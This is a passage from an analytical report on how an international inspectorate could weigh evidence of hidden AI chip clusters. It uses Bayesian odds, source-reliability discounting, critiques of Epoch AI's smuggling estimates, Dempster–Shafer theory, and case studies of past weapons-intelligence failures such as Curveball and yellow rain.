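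With enough results, the inspectorate could recalibrate its forecasts, adjusting them to correct a consistent error. If events that inspectors rate at 70% happen 85% of the time, it could report 85% whenever they say 70%. It would need the outcomes of about 65 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that analysts' forecasts in strategic intelligence were too cautious, and that moving them further from 50% removed much of the error. The five readers in the market study instead gave probabilities that were too high overall. An inspectorate should therefore base any correction on its own record. It should also be slow to apply a correction learned from construction dates to a judgement about hidden chips, where a state may be trying to mislead it.

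## Combining graded evidence into a probability

The ACH matrix ranked a hidden AI cluster first in the invented case partly because ACH has no step for base rates. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, starts from them. With several items of evidence, it becomes:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 ...

If the items are independent given the truth, the analyst can work out each ratio separately and multiply the ratios in any order. Converting a grade such as F3 into a ratio is harder.

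### Discounting an unreliable source

Suppose an engineer who has been inside a building would report AI chips 90% of the time if a hidden cluster is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 9. The ratio should be lower if the report comes from someone who may never have been inside.

Let r be the probability that the source tracks the truth, meaning that its report depends on the facts as the engineer's does. Otherwise the source makes the same report at a rate q, whatever the building contains. For a hypothesis H and a report E, the ratio becomes

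[r × P(E | H) + (1 − r) × q] / [r × P(E | not H) + (1 − r) × q]

With r = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this is (0.54 + 0.20) / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 2.8. A 40% chance that the source is just talking removes more than two thirds of the ratio. Other values of r give:

| Chance that the source tracks the truth (r) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 60% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 0% | 1 |

Doubt about the source also limits how high the ratio can go. If the engineer never made a mistake, her ratio would be infinite, but the ratio for a source with r = 0.6 and q = 0.5 still could not exceed 4. An inspectorate would therefore often gain more by finding out whether the official has been inside than by asking for more detail about what the official saw.

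The ratio also depends on q. Few people would invent a report of 1,500 liquid-cooled racks on the second floor, so q might be 0.05, and with r = 0.6 the ratio would be 7. An official from a rival government might accuse the state whatever the facts were, so q might be 0.9, and the ratio would be only 2.1. The formula does not cover a source who knows the truth and deliberately reports the opposite. If the analyst could tell that a source was doing this, the report would have a ratio below 1.

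### The building in numbers

H is hypothesis A, that the building houses an undeclared AI cluster above the threshold. Its prior is 5%, as in the example of 100 large buildings with a heavy power load. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The state says it is a mine | 0.9 | Most of the other buildings are mines, and a state hiding a cluster might have chosen another cover story |
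| 2. A shell company imported AI chips | 4 | The formula with r = 75% |
| 3. An unnamed official says AI is being trained there | 1.5 | The formula with r = 25% |
| 4. A second newspaper repeats the claim | 1 | A copy adds nothing |
| 5. The cooling equipment implies 25 to 40 MW | 1.2 | The prior already covers only buildings with a heavy load |

The five ratios multiply to 6.48. Prior odds of 5 to 95 become 32.4 to 95, a probability of about 25%. An analyst who counted the second newspaper story as new evidence would multiply by another 1.5 and get about 34%.

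Most of the increase comes from the import record, without which the probability would be 8%. A ratio of 4 is generous for a shell company rated F for reliability. If the record deserved no more trust than the official, its ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would be 11%.

The calculation is flawed because "not A" treats a mine, an ordinary data centre and a small AI cluster as one hypothesis. The power estimate was given a ratio of 1.2 partly because a small AI cluster fits it badly, but the state's claim had already made a small cluster unlikely. If the only alternative is a mine, the ratio is about 1 and the result falls to 22%. The body can avoid this problem by giving each of the four hypotheses its own prior, multiplying it by the probability of each item of evidence under that hypothesis, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

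The prior has a much larger effect than any of these corrections:

| Prior | After the evidence | If the copied story counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 9% |
| 5% | 25% | 34% |
| 10% | 42% | 52% |
| 20% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 87% | 91% |

Two governments could accept every likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether the building probably hides a cluster, because they may start from different priors. A government whose prior was above about 13% would conclude that it probably does.

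### Where the numbers could come from

A chip balance can cap the prior. If 50,000 H100-equivalents in the country are unaccounted for, they could fill at most five clusters of 10,000. With 100 suitable buildings, the average prior per building can't exceed 5%, provided the balance is right and the list of buildings is complete.

Inspectors could estimate the ratios from sites whose use they already know. For example, they could compare how often a trade database shows a matching import for declared AI clusters and for confirmed mines. Finding one for 8 of 10 clusters and 2 of 10 mines would give a ratio of 4. With so few sites, though, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 14. Owners who hide their chips also buy them differently from owners who declare them, so the ratio for hidden clusters would probably be lower.

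Estimating r requires a record of each source's past reports. In *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues mention a military data standard that defines "not usually reliable" (grade D) as less than 70% accurate over time. A source that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 70 / 30, or 2.3, which corresponds to r = 50% in the formula above. But Ulicny and colleagues point out that a record mixes easy and hard claims. A source who correctly reports that a man is in a café gets as much credit as one who correctly reports that an army is about to invade.

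The credibility number is harder to convert into a likelihood ratio because it describes how likely the report is to be true, which already includes a prior. Samet's captains gave a C3 report a 60% chance of being true. If an analyst reached 60% from a prior of 50%, the report's likelihood ratio was 1.5, but if the prior was 5%, the ratio was about 28. The grade doesn't show which prior the analyst used. People also interpret the words on the scale differently. Icard cites a study in which officers placed "probable" anywhere from 10% to 99%.

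Combining the grades directly, without numbers, has not worked either. Two independent A2 reports of the same fact can reasonably be combined into an A1. Ulicny and colleagues suggest that a B2 and a B4 could perhaps be combined into a B3, but they call the full set of rules an open issue. They add that no conclusion follows if every report is an F6.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate the number of hidden chips from mixed evidence. It estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Owners might register some of these chips under an agreement, but an inspectorate would need a figure like this one to set a prior for hidden clusters in China.

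Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and from chips on sale inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals.

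The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up 89% of that total. Epoch AI treats these two cases differently because it considers an indictment, as in the Supermicro case, stronger evidence than investigative reporting. For Supermicro, the simulation draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reaching China. The lower end is well above the $510 million that prosecutors specify because they also say that most of the servers ordered for Company-1 went to China. For Megaspeed, the simulation draws between 0 and 50,000 chips.

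The simulation then applies a general discount for inaccurate allegations, with a median accuracy of 80%, and divides by the share of diversion that anyone has detected. That share has a median of 25%, and Epoch AI gives its range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

A rough version of the calculation suggests that the share of diversion detected is the input that matters most. The midpoints of the two large cases plus all the small ones come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by an accuracy of 80% gives about 150,000, and dividing that by a detected share of 25% gives about 610,000, not far from the simulation's median of 530,000. Changing only the detected share moves the result to 190,000 at 80% or 1.5 million at 10%. The published 90% interval for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection could account for nearly all of its width.

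That guess draws on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn what they usually miss, while nobody has inspected a random sample of chip shipments.

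A single detection rate for all cases is also doubtful, because a scheme worth billions is harder to hide than one worth thousands. If reporters and prosecutors had found every scheme as large as the top two but only 10% of the smaller trade, the total would be roughly 370,000.

Dividing by 25% also counts every chip on the list as four. If Nvidia did find Megaspeed's missing chips, as it says, the rough total falls by about 180,000, to 430,000. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a claim from two people who know Alice Huang that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all 12 cases combined, but nobody has established how many of them were Megaspeed's.

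The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips for the year. For 2025, the range of vendors is wider, at 20 to 200. The estimate also allows for higher sales per vendor during the few months when American rules blocked the H20, because the *Financial Times* reported that one firm sold nearly $400 million of chips in that period.

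Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers imported without going through the market, assuming that middlemen handled about 82% of the trade. Its estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two estimates share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases are also in the resale list, though they amount to only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. A larger overlap may come from the *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion of chips on sale in mid-2025. Some of those chips were in Supermicro servers, and Epoch AI can't tell how many came from the alleged scheme. The final figure is the average of the two estimates, not their sum, so no chip is counted twice, but the overlap makes the estimates less independent than they look.

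### Why the blend is narrower than its parts

To combine the diversion and resale estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly took one draw from each simulation and averaged the two, giving diversion more weight. The top of the 90% interval is about 9 times the bottom in the diversion estimate and 10 times in the resale estimate, but only 5.5 times in the combined estimate.

Averaging narrows the range because extremes tend to cancel. The average is very low only when both draws are low, and if the draws are independent, a very low diversion figure will usually be paired with a middling or high resale figure. The median also rises, as Epoch AI notes, because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and one very high draw raises an average more than one low draw reduces it.

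Averaging two figures is legitimate when each is a little wrong for its own reasons, like readings from two thermometers. The average is then more accurate than either reading. Averaging is not legitimate when the errors have a common cause, or when the figures come from rival accounts, one of which is mistaken. If one witness says a lorry carried 100 servers and another says 900, an analyst who thinks one of them is lying shouldn't conclude that it carried about 500.

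The choice makes a large difference. The first row below is the published result. The others follow from the published medians and intervals, if both estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and diversion has 60% of the weight in the averages and the random choice:

| How the two estimates are combined | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging draws, as published | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
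| Averaging draws that are high or low together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Choosing one estimate at random in each run | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| Multiplying them by Bayes' rule as independent evidence | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

Averaging fully independent draws with the same weights gives about 290,000 to 1.5 million, which is almost the published interval. The published interval therefore seems to come from treating the two sides as independent.

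That is partly justified, because the diversion estimate depends mainly on the share detected and the resale estimate on the number and size of vendors, and an error in one need not affect the other. But both also depend on a small group of reporters and on the same researchers' sense of how much smuggling goes unseen. If the researchers underestimate that amount, both figures will be too low. A fair interval probably lies between the first two rows.

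Epoch AI guarded against the same problem elsewhere in the model. It gave vendors a shared market-wide variation and linked the three parts of 2025, because independent draws would have cancelled out and produced an unrealistically narrow range. It could have linked the diversion and resale draws too.

### Other estimates with the same inputs

Two earlier estimates seem to support the result. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of roughly 194,000 to 1.3 million.

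The three estimates are not independent. The vendor numbers come from Grunewald and Fist, who started from about 70 sellers reported by *The Wall Street Journal* and assumed that the true number could be half or double that. Epoch AI reused that range and Grunewald and Fist's range of sales per vendor. ChinaTalk adopted Grunewald and Fist's whole 2024 estimate and built a similar simulation for 2025. If *The Wall Street Journal* had missed most of the sellers, the error would affect all three estimates.

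ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes about a third of the chips were older and slower.

The intervals are hard to compare as well. The ends of ChinaTalk's interval are the sums of the ends for each year, 17,500 + 176,000 at the bottom and 780,000 + 565,000 at the top. Adding them this way assumes that an error in one year comes with an equally extreme error in the other. Epoch AI's blend is closer to the opposite assumption, so the difference in width is a poor guide to which estimate has better evidence.

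ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case. Some increase was justified, because a scheme that large suggests that others are possible. But a model that allows for undetected smuggling should have included chips like these before the case became public.

Estimates of this kind can change a lot. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later figure for the same year was 11 times as high. The later paper does reserve a 5% probability that its whole framework is wrong, a sensible precaution that an inspectorate could copy.

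A second ChinaTalk article, whose author worked separately, estimated China's total compute from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both articles put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is evidence for the total but hardly tests the smuggling figure, which is only 16% of it. If smuggling were zero or twice as large, the total would still be well inside the first article's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

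Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $34,000 a chip, the average in Megaspeed's customs data, the gap would equal about 94,000 chips. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs. However, the two countries may differ in how they record goods shipped through Hong Kong, and not every server contains AI chips.

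### Dempster–Shafer theory

Bayes' rule requires even an analyst who knows nothing about a building to divide 100% of the probability among the possible explanations. The main alternative is Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It lets the analyst assign some of the weight, called mass, to a group of explanations or to "unknown".

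Suppose the unnamed official deserves 25% trust. The analyst puts a mass of 0.25 on "A or D", because the official mentioned AI but not the size of the cluster, and 0.75 on "unknown". If the state's claim deserves 50% trust, 0.5 goes on "mine" and 0.5 on "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each from the other. It discards the product of 0.125 where the two contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

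- AI cluster of either size: 0.14
- Mine: 0.43
- Unknown: 0.43

The belief in an AI cluster is 14%, which is the mass that directly supports it. The plausibility is 57%, which is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. The belief in hypothesis A alone is zero because neither source provided evidence about size. Reporting the range from 14% to 57% makes clear how little anyone knows, which a single Bayesian probability of 35% would hide.

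The best-known objection came from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that the building is an AI cluster and another is 99% sure that it is a mine, and each gives the remaining 1% to an ordinary data centre. Although both analysts thought a data centre very unlikely, Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and makes it 100% certain, because it is the only explanation they both allow.

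Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault, since each analyst had declared the other's answer impossible. Bayes' rule would give the same result with the same zeros. If each analyst instead puts 90% on their favourite and leaves 9% on "unknown", the data centre gets about 1% and the two favourites get 47% each. The reply is fair, but an inspectorate would have to stop its analysts from ever claiming certainty, and the rule has no built-in warning for when they do.

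Other rules share the conflicting mass between the explanations instead of discarding it. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (Dezert and Smarandache, 2010) uses two such rules to decide whether to evacuate a building. An experienced analyst thought a suspect was probably nearby, a number-plate reader gave a 30% chance that a car was his, and a new analyst thought his presence improbable. The probability of danger was between 35% and 100% with one rule and between 39% and 100% with the other.

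Such intervals reflect the uncertainty in the evidence but are hard to act on. Dezert and Smarandache also converted their results into single probabilities. From the same evidence and combining rule, one conversion gave an 80% probability that the suspect was near the building in his own car, and another gave 48%. Dezert and Smarandache entered the new analyst's "improbable" as weak support for the suspect's presence, with the rest unknown, so a report that he was probably elsewhere never counted against his being there.

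The theory also doesn't correct for copied reports, so entering the official's claim twice raises the mass on AI from 0.25 to 0.44. For the building, Bayes' rule with several priors would be simpler, and it also gives a range of probabilities.

### Objections to the numbers

A result of 25% looks more precise than it is, because it comes from five guesses. Varying the prior between 1% and 20% and the import record's ratio between 1.5 and 9 gives results from 2% to 78%. When analysts publish a range, others may drop it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China but gives no interval. The number could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents or Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips, both of which came with wide ranges.

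An inspector who writes that the building "possibly" hides a cluster relies on the same uncertain guesses as one who gives a probability, but readers can't see those guesses or test how much they matter. Inspectors can at least tell from the range of 2% to 78% that they should check the import record before they spend more time on the official.

The objection that priors are invented is more serious. A government that distrusts the state can start from 20% and one that trusts it from 1%, and each will find its opinion confirmed. Leaving out the prior doesn't solve this, because an analyst who ignores base rates in effect treats the explanations as equally common. The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong. A combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise 1% to 91% and 20% to 99.6%. The evidence about the building is much weaker than that, so the answer depends largely on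 the prior.

The body could set every member's prior by the same published method, such as dividing the chip balance among suitable buildings. A state would find it harder to call the resulting prior an insult than one chosen for it alone. But the method would ignore differences between states, and some governments would object to giving past cheaters the same prior as everyone else.

An analyst can also easily bias the result. Raising each of the four ratios other than the copied story's by 20%, a change nobody would notice in any single ratio, moves the result from 25% to 41%. The body can make this harder by having a different person set each ratio without seeing the others. It could also report the combined ratio of 6.5 separately and let each government apply its own prior, so that governments would know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about their priors for the state.

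## False alarms in past weapons assessments

A false alarm is a judgement that a forbidden activity is probably or certainly taking place when it is not. If inspectors visited every building with a 25% chance of hiding an AI cluster, about three visits in four would find none, even though nobody had made a mistake. Those visits would reveal false alarms if the inspectors had told governments beforehand that the clusters were there.

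A weapons assessment can go wrong at several steps. The source may be lying, or its reliability grade may not reflect what analysts know about it. Reports that look independent may share an origin. Analysts may leave the true explanation off their list of hypotheses, or state their conclusion with more certainty than the evidence supports.

### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, on Iraq's weapons. They expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons, no revived nuclear programme, and no chemical weapons except leftovers from before 1991.

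Two American inquiries examined how the agencies had gone wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (the WMD Commission) published its *Case Study* of Iraq in 2005.

The judgement on biological weapons rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service sent out almost 100 reports of his claims that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories.

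The Germans would not let American intelligence question Curveball. The only American known to have met him before the war was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, who took part in a medical evaluation of him in May 2000. Curveball said he had been present at an accident with biological agents, and the evaluation looked for signs of exposure or vaccination. It was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason to refuse a meeting.

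Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Defense HUMINT Service saw its job as passing on his reports and left validation to the analysts who read them. The analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically sound, which showed that such laboratories could work but not that he had ever seen one. The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate then called him "credible". According to the WMD Commission, this apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgement of the man, which the Admiralty Code grades separately.

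The estimate also cited several sources for the mobile laboratories. Besides Curveball, three people had supplied one report each. One of them later recanted. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the Defense HUMINT Service had warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator. But it had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it, so analysts started using the report again two months later. An inspectorate could prevent this by linking every report to its source's current reliability grade and notifying everyone who had used the report if that grade was lowered.

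The doubts about Curveball grew but did not travel far:

- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside, and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.
- In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
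- That autumn, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The official added that his service would deny this if asked.
- In December a CIA officer argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on him. An analyst who knew the reports better argued the opposite and prevailed, and the written summary played down the objections.

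The division chief said that he warned George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Tenet's deputy before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Tenet and his deputy told the commission that they remembered no such warning. The commission found no evidence that anyone had warned Powell.

The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was out of Iraq when the supposed accident happened. Even after the invasion, two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" over his reliability, according to a passage at the end of the commission's Iraq chapter that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted.

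An AI inspectorate would make the same error if it believed an engineer's description of a hidden data hall because the cooling design made sense, without confirming that the engineer had ever worked there.

### The aluminium tubes

The main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a type of aluminium tube that analysts could examine and measure. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of these tubes, made of a high-strength alloy, and the United States obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that they were most likely rotors for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably casings for 81 mm artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Department of Energy.

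All the American agencies accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The WMD Commission argues that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave this too much weight and neglected how much better the tubes suited rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match was almost certain if the new tubes were for rockets, but unlikely if they were for centrifuges, unless Iraq had picked the dimensions as a disguise.

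The number of tubes was also odd. Making one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size, but Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run.

The CIA gained confidence from the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket specialists said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. Those specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

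When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said the same whether it was building rockets or hiding centrifuges, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Treating it as a sign of guilt meant Iraq could not have given any answer that counted in its favour.

The dissent was less independent than it looked. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to rest on forged documents. The department's analyst told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. Counting the agencies that agreed would therefore have overstated the evidence.

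The evidence did not fit the rocket explanation perfectly either. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than its rockets seemed to need, yet had accepted lower-quality local tubes just before the war. It attributed the tight tolerances to engineers who feared being blamed for inaccurate rockets. The tolerances could reasonably have puzzled an analyst in 2002, but they were a poor fit for centrifuges too.

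Inspectors would make the equivalent error at a suspected AI site if they treated large cooling units as proof of AI chips because the units could cool such chips, without checking whether the operator had installed the same model at its cryptocurrency mines.

### Estimates built on estimates

Both inquiries use the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying the first one's doubt forward. The clearest example is the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. According to the WMD Commission, the reasoning ran as follows:

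1. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots.
2. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so it was probably doing so again.
3. There were many of these movements, so the army must already have the weapons.
4. For the army to have them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step is an observation. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of the other three, given the one before, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If any step is wrong, production might still have resumed, but the images would not be evidence of it. The estimate nevertheless stated that production had begun. It also put Iraq's stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year". Earlier assessments had put it at 10 to 100 tons.

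The trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work, and the increase in activity may not have been real. American satellites began photographing suspected sites and depots much more often in March 2002, just when analysts began to notice more trucks. Some of the depots had not been photographed regularly before, so there was little to compare the new images with, and not all the analysts knew about the change in coverage.

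Doubts were also lost when analysts used a judgement about one kind of weapon to support a judgement about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too. His fabrications therefore raised confidence in a programme he had not been asked about, and a reader who saw both judgements could not tell that the chemical one relied on the biological one.

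In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that doubts about the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had similarly been lost by the time it reached the public. The government published a dossier on those weapons in September 2002, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, called it "extensive, detailed and authoritative". As PBS (2004) reported, the review concluded that readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. It singled out the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, saying the dossier should not have included it in that form. The claim came through an established source who was quoting someone else, and later checks cast doubt on it. Rating the established source as reliable would not have shown whether the person being quoted was reliable.

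Lord Butler's review described validating a report as including a check on the motives of everyone involved, such as the wish to please or to earn money, according to extracts printed by The Independent. He also found that Britain had to withdraw key claims from agents in Iraq as unreliable after the war, according to the Acronym Institute's summary.

An AI inspectorate would be layering if it inferred a chip count from a power estimate, a training run from the chip count, and a treaty breach from the training run, and passed on only the central estimate at each step.

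### Kumchang-ri

In 1998, American intelligence agencies saw a large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The country had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under the 1994 Agreed Framework. American officials suspected that the site would house a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium.

Satellite images correctly showed digging, but could not show what it was for. North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to allow an inspection. The United States and North Korea made a deal on 16 March 1999, and a team of 14 Americans went underground that May. They found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex, most of it still bare rock. It was unchanged on a second visit a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

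The visit could rule out a working nuclear plant because, although North Korea had had months to remove equipment, it could hardly have turned finished halls back into bare rock. The State Department also judged that the tunnels, as laid out, were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium.

The May 1999 visit could not establish what North Korea had meant to build. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), the State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be expected. The absence of equipment was therefore weak evidence about the plan, because the site would have been empty at that stage whether it was meant for nuclear work or as a warehouse. The visit also could not rule out a later conversion or another site elsewhere.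 North Korea might also have changed its plans after the Americans found the site.

How much the United States paid for access to Geumchang-ri depends on whether its food aid was payment. North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States offered a pilot project to grow potatoes. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says that North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The American government insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian. The Arms Control Association notes press reports of a confidential document promising 500,000 tons in exchange for access, but also notes that the United States had given the same amount the year before, when there was no inspection. North Korea would therefore probably have received some of the food without granting access.

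This was the mildest of the failures, because officials treated their suspicion as a reason to investigate. The weak step in their reasoning was inferring the purpose of an excavation from its existence. Inspectors would make the same mistake if they saw a windowless hall being built beside a new substation and reported an AI cluster before any chips had been delivered.

### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance on their villages, after which people vomited, bled and died. Similar accounts came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds. The first evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins. In 1982 the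 US government attributed more than 10,000 deaths in the three countries to chemical and toxin attacks.

Three kinds of evidence seemed to agree. Refugees described the attacks, doctors recorded symptoms that toxins could cause, and chemists found toxins in samples from plants and, later, from alleged victims. If the three had been independent, and each had been five times as likely with toxin attacks as without them, together they would have multiplied the odds of toxin attacks by 125.

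The interviews, the symptoms and the doctors' reports each turned out to be weaker evidence than they had seemed. Interviewers had often looked for people who said they had been attacked, and had not always separated what those people saw from what they had heard from others. Vomiting, bleeding and skin disease also have many other causes among people fleeing a war through the jungle. A doctor's report was not independent evidence of the attacks if the doctor had learned of the symptoms from a patient who believed the attacks had happened.

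The chemical analysis mattered most because it was the only evidence that pointed to a particular poison. But the positive results came mainly from the Minnesota laboratory, and the rest from one at Rutgers University. The US Army's laboratory and Britain's at Porton Down tested dozens of samples and did not confirm those results. Trace analysis is prone to contamination and false positives, so a result that other laboratories can't repeat should carry little weight.

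Under a microscope, the yellow spots were full of pollen. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the spots, that they were bee faeces. The pollen grains came from plants native to the region and were hollow, as they are after bees digest the contents. Asian honeybees leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, often flying too high for anyone below to notice them. In 1984 Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where such a shower fell on them. Chinese scientists had already investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in 1976 and reached the same conclusion, but nobody in the American government seems to have known of their work.

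American officials replied that the attackers might have mixed pollen into the poison to help it lodge in the body. This reply had the same flaw as the cover-story argument about the tubes, because it turned the best evidence for another explanation into evidence for the original one. It also did not explain why an attacker would collect pollen that bees had already digested.

Defenders of the charge argue, more persuasively, that bee faeces explain the spots but not the deaths. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records in 2007 and concluded that the evidence as a whole supported chemical or toxin attacks. They gave weight to matches between refugees' accounts and separate information about military activity. Defenders also say that toxins could have decayed before the negative tests. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

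The match between the reported attacks and military activity is good evidence that the Hmong were under attack, which few people dispute. It is much weaker evidence that the weapon was a toxin rather than bullets, smoke or a riot-control gas. Decay of the toxin could explain some negative test results, but those results still wouldn't be evidence that it was used. The specific claim about trichothecenes is therefore probably false, though it is harder to rule out that some villagers were exposed to another chemical. A UN team that investigated at the time could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

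Inspectors would make the equivalent error at an AI site if they treated neighbours' complaints of heat and noise, which any data centre produces, as confirmation of one laboratory's identification of a chip fragment.

### Whether grading or ACH would have helped

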